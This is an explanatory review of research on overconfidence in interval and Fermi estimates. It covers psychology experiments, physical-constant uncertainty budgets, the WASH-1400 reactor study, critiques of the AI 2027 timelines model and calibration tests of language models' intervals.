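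Expertise did not reduce overconfidence in McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv's *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?* They asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, for 90% intervals about both the IT industry and the university, so each group knew one subject well. People's intervals were better centred on the subject they knew, which raised coverage, but also narrower, which lowered it, and the two effects cancelled out. If this carries over to Fermi estimates, asking an expert about each factor should make the central estimate more accurate without making the final interval more likely to contain the true value.

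### More information and more confidence

Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, report three studies in which people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information relevant to a judgement. In one study, college football experts predicted the results of games from information about the teams, without knowing which teams they were, according to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for how little of the extra information they can use.

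Extra information can even reduce accuracy. In *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), people predicted sports results with or without the team names. Those who knew the names believed this helped them, but it made them rely less on the statistics and bet on familiar teams against the odds. When real money was at stake, fans who knew the names earned less.

An older experiment that asked for intervals found the opposite. Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, asked people for the 5th and 95th percentiles of a set of similar quantities. The intervals were too narrow, as usual, but people with more information were less overconfident because they gave wider intervals and more accurate predictions. People with little information gave more extreme estimates and were more certain of them.

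Writing down factors doesn't give an estimator new facts, but it brings more material to mind. Tsai and colleagues' evidence suggests that this could make the estimator more confident than the material justifies. Peterson and Pitz's result suggests that it could also reveal how much the estimator doesn't know. People who decomposed their estimates in MacGregor and Armstrong's study became slightly less confident, which fits the second account better. The kind of material probably matters more than the amount, and some direct evidence supports this.

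### Reasons for and against an answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. People chose an answer and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions normally. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer, spending about three minutes on each question.

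In the second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote one reason that supported it, one that contradicted it, or one of each. The table shows the gap between the average stated probability and the share of correct answers.

| Reasons written down | Gap without reasons | Gap with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| One supporting reason | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
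| One contradicting reason | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

Listing every reason removed most of the overconfidence. Confidence fell by 2.3 points, which accounted for less than half of the reduction. The rest came from a 4-point rise in the share of correct answers, though that rise, taken by itself, could be due to chance.

The changes in the other three rows are also small enough to be due to chance. But Koriat and colleagues also used a finer measure, which compares stated probabilities with hit rates separately at each level of confidence. Scores on this measure improved significantly for people who wrote a contradicting reason and hardly changed for those who wrote a supporting one. The researchers conclude that people already think of supporting reasons unprompted. Contradicting reasons were hard to produce. The researchers excluded eleven people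 from the contradicting-reason group's analysis because they wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, although including them didn't change the result.

The group that wrote one supporting and one contradicting reason should have improved too, and it is harder to explain why it didn't. Its contradicting reasons often only qualified the supporting ones. Another group, which wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, didn't improve either.

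These results bear on whether decomposition helps only because it takes more effort. People who wrote a supporting reason also did extra work, but it did not help them. Koriat and colleagues advise people who want to judge how much they know to work harder, but say the effort will achieve little unless it goes into finding reasons against their answer.

A formula for the number of piano tuners resembles a list of supporting reasons, because every line leads towards the answer. Writing it down should therefore improve calibration only a little, while writing down why the result might be far too high or far too low should improve it more. The analogy is loose, because the evidence on listing reasons comes from questions with two possible answers, and Soll and Klayman found much less overconfidence on such questions than with intervals.

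### What people miss in a list

A fault tree sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. A tree for a car that won't start might have branches for the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and "all other problems". If the ignition accounts for 20% of failures and "all other problems" for 10%, removing the ignition branch should raise the share for "all other problems" to 30%.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, found that people were "quite insensitive" to what had been left out of a fault tree. A branch also seemed more important to them when it was split into two that covered the same failures. Adding detail to the tree made only a small difference.

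Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the missing probability. People may fail to think of causes the tree doesn't mention, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Failure to think of unmentioned causes was a broad threat to such estimates, and uncertainty about the branches added to it.

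A Fermi formula is also a list, and the estimator usually wrote it, which might make missing factors even harder to notice. Adding a factor for "everything else" may then help less than it should. In the piano-tuner example, the unlisted factor needed an interval of ×/÷ 3. An estimator who couldn't think of anything missing might give it ×/÷ 1.2, which would barely change the final range and leave its coverage at about 75%. Nobody in these experiments multiplied factors, so this is a guess about how the effect would carry over.

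The way a list divides the possibilities also affects the probabilities people give. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) showed in five studies that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal share for each category they see. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it also affected leading experts in decision analysis.

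Suppose someone believes there is a 30% chance that a city has more than 50 piano tuners, but moves only halfway from equal shares to that belief. The answer then depends on the categories:

| Categories | Equal shares give "more than 50" | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50; 51–100; more than 100 | 67% | 48% |
| Up to 10; 11–25; 26–50; more than 50 | 25% | 27.5% |

The same bias toward equal shares may affect chains of stages. Each stage has two categories, passing and failing, so equal shares would be 50% each. That is also the highest probability Nate Silver gave Donald Trump at any stage. Fox and Clemen didn't test such chains, but if their result applies to them, it would help explain why people are reluctant to use high probabilities there.

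The extra weight that people give to listed items can also be useful. Kruger and Evans (2004) found that people underestimated the duration of a task by less if they first unpacked it into its parts. People tend to underestimate how long tasks will take (the planning fallacy), so anything that raises their estimates is likely to make them more accurate. Estimates rose in a similar way in the fault-tree experiments when a single branch was split into two. If people already overestimate a quantity, the same increase would presumably make their estimates less accurate. It also moves the centre of the estimate without necessarily widening the range.

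### Asking for each end separately

The form of the question changes people's intervals even if they think about the same things. Soll and Klayman compared three formats. In the usual one, people gave a range they were 80% sure contained the answer. In the second, they gave a number they were 90% sure was too low and then a number they were 90% sure was too high, which together also form an 80% interval. In the third, they gave a middle value as well.

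Coverage was 39% with the single question and 57% with the two separate ones, still 23 points short of the nominal 80%. Because the wording changed the result, people weren't simply reporting a fixed opinion. Soll and Klayman favour the explanation that separate questions make people search their memory twice, which brings up a wider range of evidence.

People are also less overconfident when they judge the probability that a given range contains the answer than when they choose the range themselves. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) describes a method from Winman, Hansson and Juslin that uses this difference. The person sees an interval and estimates the probability that it contains the answer. If the estimate is below the target probability, the next interval is wider, and if it is above, the next one is narrower, until the estimate matches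 the target. The final intervals were less overconfident than ones people produced directly, but the benefit disappeared when people went back to giving ordinary intervals.

The easiest way to apply this to a Fermi estimate would be to ask for the low and high ends of each factor as two separate questions. If the factors' errors are independent, the improvement should carry over to the product.

### Assigning probabilities to the whole range

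Haran and colleagues went further and made people consider every possible value. Their method divides the full range into categories, such as temperatures of 40–49°F and 50–59°F, and people give each category a probability so that the total is 100%. A program then builds a 90% interval by starting with the most probable category and adding its neighbours until it reaches 90%. They compared the results with ordinary 90% intervals in three experiments:

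| Question | People | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature in Pittsburgh a month later | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| High temperature in Washington a month later | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The improvement is large in all three experiments, though only the first comes close to 90%. Both temperature experiments are weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of participants, because each tested everyone against nearly the same value. The actual temperatures were between 67°F and 73°F in Pittsburgh and between 31°F and 40°F in Washington. The third experiment is more convincing because it used 16 presidents.

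The centres of the intervals were no closer to the truth, so people didn't know more after going through the whole range. In the third experiment, the average width doubled from 18 to 36 years. If the errors followed a bell curve and everyone's intervals were equally wide, doubling the width of the ordinary intervals without asking any more questions would have raised coverage to about 86%. This estimate is rough because people's widths varied a lot, but it shows how much simply widening the intervals might achieve.

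The Pittsburgh experiment also tested the two-question format, which asks for the 5th and 95th percentiles. These intervals averaged 33°F wide, compared with 24°F for ordinary intervals, but coverage was 74% for both. This is less encouraging than Soll and Klayman's result. A few people gave extremely wide ranges, which raised the average width but did little for coverage.

The number of categories also affected the answers. In the Washington experiment, some people saw a range divided into 20 categories and others saw the same range divided into ten. Those with 20 gave some probability to 6.4 categories on average, compared with 4.2 for those with ten. They would have needed to use twice as many categories to cover the same width, so the finer categories led to narrower intervals. Fox and Clemen's partition effect would produce this pattern, and whoever chooses the categories therefore partly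 determines the width of the interval.

### Whether wider intervals mean less confidence

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubted that Haran's method makes people less confident. People who see a row of categories may feel they should assign some probability to each one, even those they consider impossible. Their intervals would then widen even though their confidence hadn't changed.

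To avoid this problem, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence the same way. In ten preregistered studies, people gave a best guess about an upcoming sports result or other people's preferences. Some also assigned probabilities to the whole range of possible answers. Everyone then rated their confidence in their best guess, usually by giving the probability that it was within a certain distance of the truth. In one study of American football scores, people on average gave themselves a 60.5% chance of being within 5 points, but 37.7% of them were.

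Assigning probabilities to the whole range of possible answers usually raised people's confidence slightly, although the researchers had expected it to reduce confidence. In a study with 1,816 participants, people who assigned these probabilities reported confidence 4 to 5 points higher than people who made only a best guess. It made no difference whether they assigned the probabilities before or after guessing, and their guesses were no more accurate.

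Two later studies, with about 2,000 participants between them, showed that assigning probabilities raised people's confidence by about 5 points, whether or not they had first ticked the ranges that might contain the answer. Ticking ranges alone didn't change confidence significantly. Most people put more than half of the probability on the three ranges closest to their guess, and Hu and Simmons think seeing this convinced people they had been right. More than 60% of those who did both tasks gave some probability to ranges they hadn't ticked as possible, as the objection to Haran's method predicts.

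Despite this, most studies that compared the two found, as Haran and colleagues had, that intervals calculated from people's probabilities were wider than ordinary ones. The studies disagree more about whether the effect lasts. In Haran's third experiment, people who had first worked through the whole range later gave ordinary intervals averaging 21 years wide, compared with 16 for those who hadn't. Hu and Simmons tried to reproduce this carry-over effect and couldn't.

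So the method seems to improve the interval without improving the person's judgement of how much they know. Someone who needs a range for each factor can still benefit from the method if they use the calculated range and don't narrow it afterwards because they feel surer. It would be unwise to expect the practice to improve their later estimates.

### Overconfidence or a preference for informative answers

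These inconsistencies have led to a dispute about why people give narrow intervals. One view is that people are too sure of what they know. Another is that people asked for a 90% interval give up some accuracy to be informative, as they would in conversation, and don't believe they are 90% likely to be right. For example, a friend who asks when a train arrives wants to hear "around six", and would find "between four and midnight" a strange answer even if it was the speaker's 90% interval.

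Several findings support the second view. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* recounts that Teigen and Jørgensen asked people for 90% intervals and later asked how many of those intervals would contain the true value. People gave much lower figures, such as 50%. In other experiments, people gave intervals of nearly the same width whether they were asked for 75% or 99% intervals, which makes little sense if they are reporting percentiles. In one of Hu and Simmons's studies, the width of people's intervals was almost unrelated to whether they would bet on their own predictions, but their stated confidence did predict it.

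But people are also overconfident when nobody asks for an interval. Mannes and Moore, in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, inferred people's certainty from how they changed their estimates when one kind of error was worse than the other. For example, if each minute of being late for a train is nine times as bad as each minute of waiting for it, a traveller should allow enough time to be 90% sure of catching it. The less sure the traveller is of the journey time, the more extra time they need to allow. Mannes and Moore found that people adjusted their estimates less than they should have, given what they actually knew. A wish to sound informative can't easily explain this result, or the gap between 60.5% and 37.7% in Hu and Simmons's football study.

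Both explanations are probably partly right. Suppose people's 90% intervals contain the truth 50% of the time, but people say they expect 60% when asked how often their intervals will be right. Then 30 points of the 40-point shortfall come from how they understand the request for an interval, and 10 come from real overconfidence. The first part should be easier to correct, because people already know that their intervals are too narrow.

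An estimator with a table of factors could use this by asking how many out of ten such ranges would contain the true value. If the answer is six, the ranges are really 60% intervals. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 90% interval is about 1.95 times as wide as a 60% one on that scale, so ×/÷ 2 becomes ×/÷ 3.9. Correcting all four piano-tuner factors this way would widen the final range from ×/÷ 2.9 to about ×/÷ 8, which is roughly 5 to 300 tuners. Nobody in these experiments tried this correction on a Fermi estimate, and it would leave any real overconfidence in place.

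## Records of professional multi-step estimates checked against later knowledge

Most people in those experiments spent a few minutes on each question. Physicists, engineers and professional forecasters can spend years on one estimate, listing every source of error they know of and working out how large each might be. Later measurements or events sometimes show whether the resulting intervals were wide enough.

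### How physicists build an uncertainty budget

A physicist usually calculates a constant by putting several measured quantities into a formula and correcting the result for known disturbances. The uncertainty budget lists the standard deviation each input or correction contributes. For example, if someone measures the speed of light by timing a flash over a known distance, the distance might contribute 3 parts per million, the time 4, and the correction for the air along the path 12. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the speed is the square root of 3² + 4² + 12², or 13 parts per million. For errors this small, this is the same calculation as the rule for products.

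More data can make the entries that come from the scatter of repeated readings as small as the physicist likes, but it doesn't shrink those that rest on judgement about an instrument or a theory. The list can be long. In an example from *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2017), one method of finding the proton's radius needs more than 20 theoretical corrections, any of which could be wrong even if the measurement is perfect.

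An uncertainty budget can't include a disturbance that nobody has thought of. Current leaking from a local railway flowed through the vacuum pipe of an electron collider near Geneva and altered the machine's magnetic field, which affected measurements of a particle's mass. Nobody considered the trains during the collider's first five years, and physicists found the effect only after better monitoring showed unexplained variations in the field.

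### Later values of the physical constants

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared old measurements of constants such as the speed of light with newer ones. They counted how often the newer result differed from the old one by more than 2.3 reported standard deviations. If errors were normally distributed and the error budgets were correct, this would happen 2% of the time. According to Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, it happened about 10% to 40% of the time. Nominal 98% intervals therefore contained the newer result only 60% to 90% of the time. If the errors were normally distributed, the intervals should have been roughly 1.4 to 2.8 times as wide.

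The lower figure is weaker evidence against the budgets than it seems, because new measurements also have errors. If a new measurement were exactly as uncertain as the old one, 10% of new results would fall outside the limits even with perfect budgets. But newer measurements are usually more precise, and their errors can't explain 40%.

Committees also publish recommended values, which are meant to account for every source of uncertainty. CCSP's *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft chapter for the US Climate Change Science Program, cites Henrion and Fischhoff's history of the speed of light, in which the error bar on the recommended value excluded today's value for about 25 years in the early twentieth century. The bar covered only one standard deviation on each side, so even a well-calibrated committee would miss about a third of the time. Successive recommendations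 also relied on many of the same experiments, so the misses over those 25 years may reflect little more than one mistake.

In 1961 the recommended mass of the electron was 0.510976 MeV/c², with a standard error of 0.000007. By 1990 it was 0.510999. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, notes that the old value was 3.3 standard errors too low. The interval was too narrow even though the estimate was very accurate, with an error of less than one part in 20,000.

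### Disagreements between 41,000 measurements

Bailey's analysis is much larger. It covers 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, from particle masses to the effects of medical treatments. Most of these quantities have no independently known true value, so Bailey compared measurements in pairs, dividing the difference between them by its expected standard deviation:

*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²)

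Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two results and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are their reported standard uncertainties. The last column below shows how much wider the ranges would have to be for 95% of the differences to fall inside a nominal 95% range.

| Type of measurement | *z* above 2 | *z* above 5 | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected with bell-shaped errors | 4.6% | 0.00006% | None |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 1.9 times |
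| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 2.0 times |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 1.8 times |
| Seven physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 3.7 times |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 4.6 times |

Small disagreements were only somewhat more common than expected. For the constants, 42% of pairs differed by more than one standard deviation, compared with an expected 32%. Disagreements of more than five standard deviations were over 100,000 times as common as expected. Researchers therefore judge the usual size of their errors fairly well but greatly underestimate how often large errors occur. Doubling every interval would do much more to correct the excess of small disagreements than the excess of large ones.

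When physicists later found the cause of a large error, it was often an assumption or calculation that nobody had doubted. In 1996 a German team reported a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 standard deviations from the accepted one. It took eight years to find the cause, a plausible but wrong assumption about part of the apparatus. A recommended value of another constant shifted by 6.5 standard deviations because of a mistake in a long theoretical calculation.

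Bailey's comparison of nuclear lifetime measurements bears on whether careful work on the listed items can make an interval worse. He split the measurements by their stated precision. Where the uncertainty was above 0.5% of the value, the typical disagreement matched the stated uncertainties. Where it was below 0.5%, the typical disagreement was almost twice what the stated uncertainties implied. The earlier piano-tuner calculation would predict this pattern if researchers reduce the errors they know about and an unlisted one stays the same size, but other differences between the two groups could also produce it.

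Large disagreements over the constants are considerably rarer when Newton's gravitational constant is excluded. Six leading national laboratories agreed closely on physical standards such as length and mass, where they share methods and compare results regularly, but did much worse on chemical analyses, such as the amount of mercury in salmon. Bailey warns that agreement is easier to achieve than accuracy, since laboratories that use the same method can share its errors. In physics, measurements published close together agree better than those published years apart, which suggests that expectations or common methods influence the results. Bailey's figures may therefore understate the errors.

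### Energy and population forecasts

Forecasts allow a more direct check because the true value eventually becomes known. Shlyakhter examined US government projections of energy use in 1990, broken down by fuel and by sector of the economy. Each projection had a low and a high value but no stated probability. He assumed that the forecasters meant a 68% range, which was cautious because a higher level would make them look more overconfident. The curve that best fits the errors implies that almost half of the outcomes lay more than two standard deviations from the forecast, instead of the expected 5%.

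The 1987 projections were generally more accurate than the 1983 projections, but their ranges were also narrower, so they were about as overconfident. Projections of totals for whole sectors were no better calibrated than projections of their parts.

Population forecasts had similar problems. Shlyakhter compared United Nations projections made in 1973 for 1985 with the actual populations. Among the 114 of 164 countries whose errors were below ten standard deviations, large errors were still far more common than they would be under a bell curve. Some of these errors may arise from reading the projections as probability ranges when demographers didn't intend them that way. A "high" projection may only describe what happens if birth rates stay high, without implying any particular chance that the population will be lower.

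### The Reactor Safety Study

Severe reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their probability by counting them, so they calculate it from events that happen more often. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's first attempt to do this for a whole plant. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a regulator named Hanauer, who supported the study, asked at the outset, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

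The calculation begins with an event such as a burst pipe and follows what could happen next, depending on whether there is electric power, whether the emergency cooling starts, and whether the building contains the radiation. Each outcome has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that accident. Engineers use a fault tree to calculate the probability that a system such as the cooling fails. If any one of several parts can stop the system, they add the parts' failure probabilities, which is close enough when those are small. If the system stops only when every backup fails, they multiply the backups' failure probabilities.

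Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the backups fail independently. Suppose a cooling pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and one pump is enough to cool the reactor. Suppose also that one failure in ten has a cause that disables every pump at once, such as a flooded room or a technician setting all the valves wrongly.

| Pumps installed | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail with the shared cause |
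|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 10,000 |

The shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each pump's failures, yet it makes the second column wrong by a factor of 100 for two pumps and 100,000 for three. More precise data on individual pumps wouldn't reveal the mistake. A shared cause affected the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, when a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables that served several safety systems.

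Rasmussen's team knew that parts can fail from a shared cause. Where it lacked data, it sometimes took the geometric mean of two extreme probabilities, one assuming that the parts fail independently and the other that they always fail together. For two of these pumps, that gives √(1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000), or about 1 in 32,000. This is a much better estimate than 1 in a million, but the choice of midpoint isn't based on evidence about pumps.

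### What the Lewis review found

The study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. Its charts gave the probabilities of nuclear accidents an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction. A group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the work for the commission in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). The reviewers could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed the error bounds were in general "greatly understated", according to an NRC account of the review. They blamed thin data, the difficulty of quantifying shared causes and some questionable statistical methods.

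Lewis repeated the distinction in a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. He said that his group had no reason to think the risk itself was overstated or understated but was sure about the uncertainty, and that he thought Rasmussen agreed. He also commended the method.

The industry accepted part of this criticism. In Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, consultants argued that the study had probably made reactors look 12 times more dangerous than they were, and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. According to *WASH-1400* (1981), a report from the industry's own research institute disagreed about the error bars, concluding that the bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly". People who thought the study too pessimistic could therefore agree with its critics that the range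 was too narrow.

In January 1979 the commission said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, in a statement quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group.

### What operating experience showed

Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American light-water reactors, the type the study covered, had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years in total by then. At one melted core per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melted core by then was at most about 2.5%.

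Later operating experience makes this apparent failure less clear. These reactors have now run for more than 4,000 reactor-years in the United States without another melted core. The study's rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years implies about 0.2 accidents over that time, or an 18% chance of at least one. One accident in 4,000 reactor-years gives a 90% interval for the true rate of about 1 in 840 to 1 in 78,000. The study's estimate is well inside that interval, but so is a rate ten times higher, which would be outside the study's own range. Engineers also changed equipment and training after 1979, so the early and late years don't have the same risk.

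The strongest evidence about shared causes comes from the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, where an earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators. Three reactor cores melted. If each reactor had an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of melting per year, the chance of all three melting in the same year would be 1 in 8 trillion. The accident shows that a rate per reactor is a poor guide to accidents that affect several reactors together, though it doesn't test the 1975 study's figures, because that study didn't assess the site.

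The study correctly found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which regulators concentrated on at the time. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. Splitting the problem into parts had shown where the danger lay, even though the overall probability should have had a much wider range. The method remained in use despite the criticism, and the NRC describes it as playing a major role in regulation today.

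### The AI 2027 timelines model

One forecast shows how a single assumption about a curve can outweigh many carefully estimated inputs. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems become better than the best human programmers in March 2027. A separate model supported the date. One version starts from the "time horizon" of current AI systems, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the systems can complete at a given success rate.

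The forecasters estimated today's horizon, the horizon a superhuman programmer would need, and how quickly the horizon doubles. They then allowed for AI speeding up AI research. They gave most inputs ranges, and a computer repeatedly drew values from those ranges to produce a distribution of dates. In a large share of the runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

The physicist who writes as titotal took this curve apart. In titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the central objection is that the curve forces an early date almost regardless of the other inputs. The reason is a geometric series. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time, then all the doublings together, however many there are, take

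5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 5 / 0.1 = 50 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting value. Suppose superhuman programming needs a horizon of about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. The table compares a realistic starting value with an absurd one.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Each takes 10% less time | Each takes five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13 | 37 months | 65 months |
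| About 1 second | 23 | 46 months | 115 months |

Making today's AI a thousand times less capable delays the result by only about eight months with the accelerating curve, but by more than four years with steady doubling. Reducing the 10% to 5% matters more than the thousandfold change, since it moves the first date from 37 months to 49, yet the 10% was a single number with no range.

*The practical value of flawed models*, written by someone who had already tried out the model's code, treats the curve as suspicious enough to set its probability to about zero. The forecasters defended the curve by arguing that an AI that can finish tasks of any length has no finite horizon, so the doublings should speed up at some point. They also considered their model the least bad one available, and said that publishing it allowed critics like titotal to find its faults. The argument for eventual acceleration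 is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, and the date depends on both.

### Later revisions and the position in late 2026

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, released a revised model in June 2025. In titotal's view, it resolved some of the objections but left most unresolved. At the end of the year, the group replaced it with the much larger AI Futures Model.

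The new model has 33 parameters and still depends on the curve. A researcher at METR, which measures time horizons, reports in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that the parameter controlling whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially could move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049. The researcher built an alternative with eight parameters, partly because complex models can be more sensitive to their assumptions and harder to understand.

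The forecasters have moved their estimates both later and earlier. Their newer milestone is an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason given was a new version of the time-horizon measurements. The change is large for three months but small compared with the 21 years that one parameter can account for.

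More data may not narrow the range either. When a reader asked how much another year would reduce the uncertainty, the AI Futures Project replied that the uncertainty should fall on average but could easily rise. If progress looked slower than expected, the possible dates would spread over more years.

As of December 2026, neither the scenario's date of March 2027 nor the later median of mid-2028 has arrived. titotal's criticism doesn't depend on the outcome, because a superhuman programmer in 2027 would make the central estimate look accurate without showing that the range was justified.

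### Limits of the records

These records have no control group, because nobody asked the physicists for a direct 98% interval before they drew up their budgets. The records therefore can't show whether itemizing made the intervals narrower or wider. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that when people judge quantities directly, 20% to 45% of true values typically fall outside their 98% ranges. Henrion and Fischhoff's figure for physical constants is slightly better, at 10% to 40%. The people and questions are too different for this comparison to prove much, but it doesn't support the idea that itemized budgets are worse than unaided judgement.

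The reactor study and the AI forecast are also well known partly because critics found serious faults in them. A sound calculation that nobody disputed would be much less likely to appear in a history of the subject. Bailey's data have less of this problem because he chose quantities that had at least five measurements, whether or not the measurements agreed. Some professional estimates have held up. Taylor and Cohen (1990) reported in *Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* that new results had moved the values recommended in 1986 by less than two standard deviations. Weather forecasters are well calibrated on rain and daily temperatures, which Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute to making many similar forecasts and quickly learning the results.

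Reactor engineers and AI forecasters rarely have many outcomes to check their estimates against. Half a century of American reactor operation has produced one melted core, and the AI forecast will eventually turn out right or wrong only once.

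## Tests of the intervals that language models give

A language model can answer a thousand questions in an afternoon, so researchers can measure the coverage of its intervals far more precisely than that of a human expert's intervals. Nearly every test has found overconfidence. Some studies found that a model's intervals improved when it reasoned for longer, but others found no consistent change.

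### Fermi questions

In October 2025, Epstein and colleagues tested models on 500 Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. Their prompt allowed brief reasoning, limited the response to 256 tokens (word fragments), and asked for an interval whose ends were whole powers of ten. The main models were small and are now old: GPT-4o-mini (July 2024), Claude 3.5 Haiku (late 2024), and a 2025 xAI model, named Grok 3 Mini in the paper's text but Grok 4 Fast in its results table. On average, their 99% intervals contained the reference answer about 65% of the time.

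For GPT-4o-mini, asking for a higher probability made almost no difference:

| Nominal level | Coverage of stated intervals | Coverage of intervals built from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

For the last column, the researchers told the model to answer with an integer only, looked up the probability it assigned to each possible integer, and built intervals from those probabilities. These intervals were wider than the ones the model stated, so its probabilities evidently contained more uncertainty. The wider intervals had a worse interval score at the 90% level (33 against 28) but a better one at the two higher levels. The integer-only answers also involved no written reasoning, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to conclude that reasoning made the stated intervals narrow.

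The reference answers are rough, and at least one, the 10<sup>13</sup> pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, is wrong. The state's area is about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny covers about 2.85 square centimetres, so the real number is about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>. A model that answered "10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>" would be right, but the benchmark would record a miss. Errors like this reduce coverage at every nominal level, but they probably don't explain most of the shortfall. About a third of the reference answers would have to be wrong to lower a well-calibrated model's coverage from 99% to 65%, which seems unlikely when the intervals built from token probabilities contained 90% of those answers.

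### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

Epstein and colleagues explain the flat coverage with a "perception tunnel". They assume that everything a model could recall or work out about a question implies a full distribution for the answer. But each time the model answers, it uses only a slice of that distribution as if it were the whole. The slice always holds the same share of the probability, β, but its position varies at random.

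A 90% interval leaves out 5% of the slice at each end, so it contains 0.9 × β of the full distribution. If β is 0.65, coverage should be about 59% at a nominal 90%, 62% at 95% and 64% at 99%. GPT-4o-mini's actual coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%. With 500 questions, each figure has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so the fit is reasonable. But the results would fit just as well if GPT-4o-mini ignored the requested probability and gave the same interval for a question at all three levels.

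Asking the same question many times would separate these explanations. With β at 0.65, the lower ends of repeated 90% intervals should be spread evenly between the 3rd and 38th percentiles of the full distribution. The 5th percentile of those lower ends is then the 5th percentile of the full distribution:

3.25 + 0.05 × (38.25 − 3.25) = 5

The same holds at the upper end. Epstein and colleagues prove that pooling intervals this way recovers the right interval for any β if their assumptions hold, but they don't report trying it. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the repeated intervals will nearly coincide and pooling them will help little.

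An earlier study contains the data for a partial test. In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini each question five times. One of their methods for combining answers merged three of the five intervals into one, running from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end. The questions came from financial reports (FinQA), medical exams and MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge.

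The tunnel hypothesis predicts how much this should help. On the medical questions, single intervals at the 95% level had 60% coverage, which implies a β of 0.63. That leaves 0.37 of the distribution for the slices to move in, and three random positions span half of that range on average. The combined interval should therefore gain 18 points of coverage and reach 79%.

| Questions | One interval | Three combined, predicted | Three combined, observed |
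|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reports | 21% | 60% | 36% |
| Medical exams | 60% | 79% | 71% |
| MMLU | 67% | 82% | 76% |

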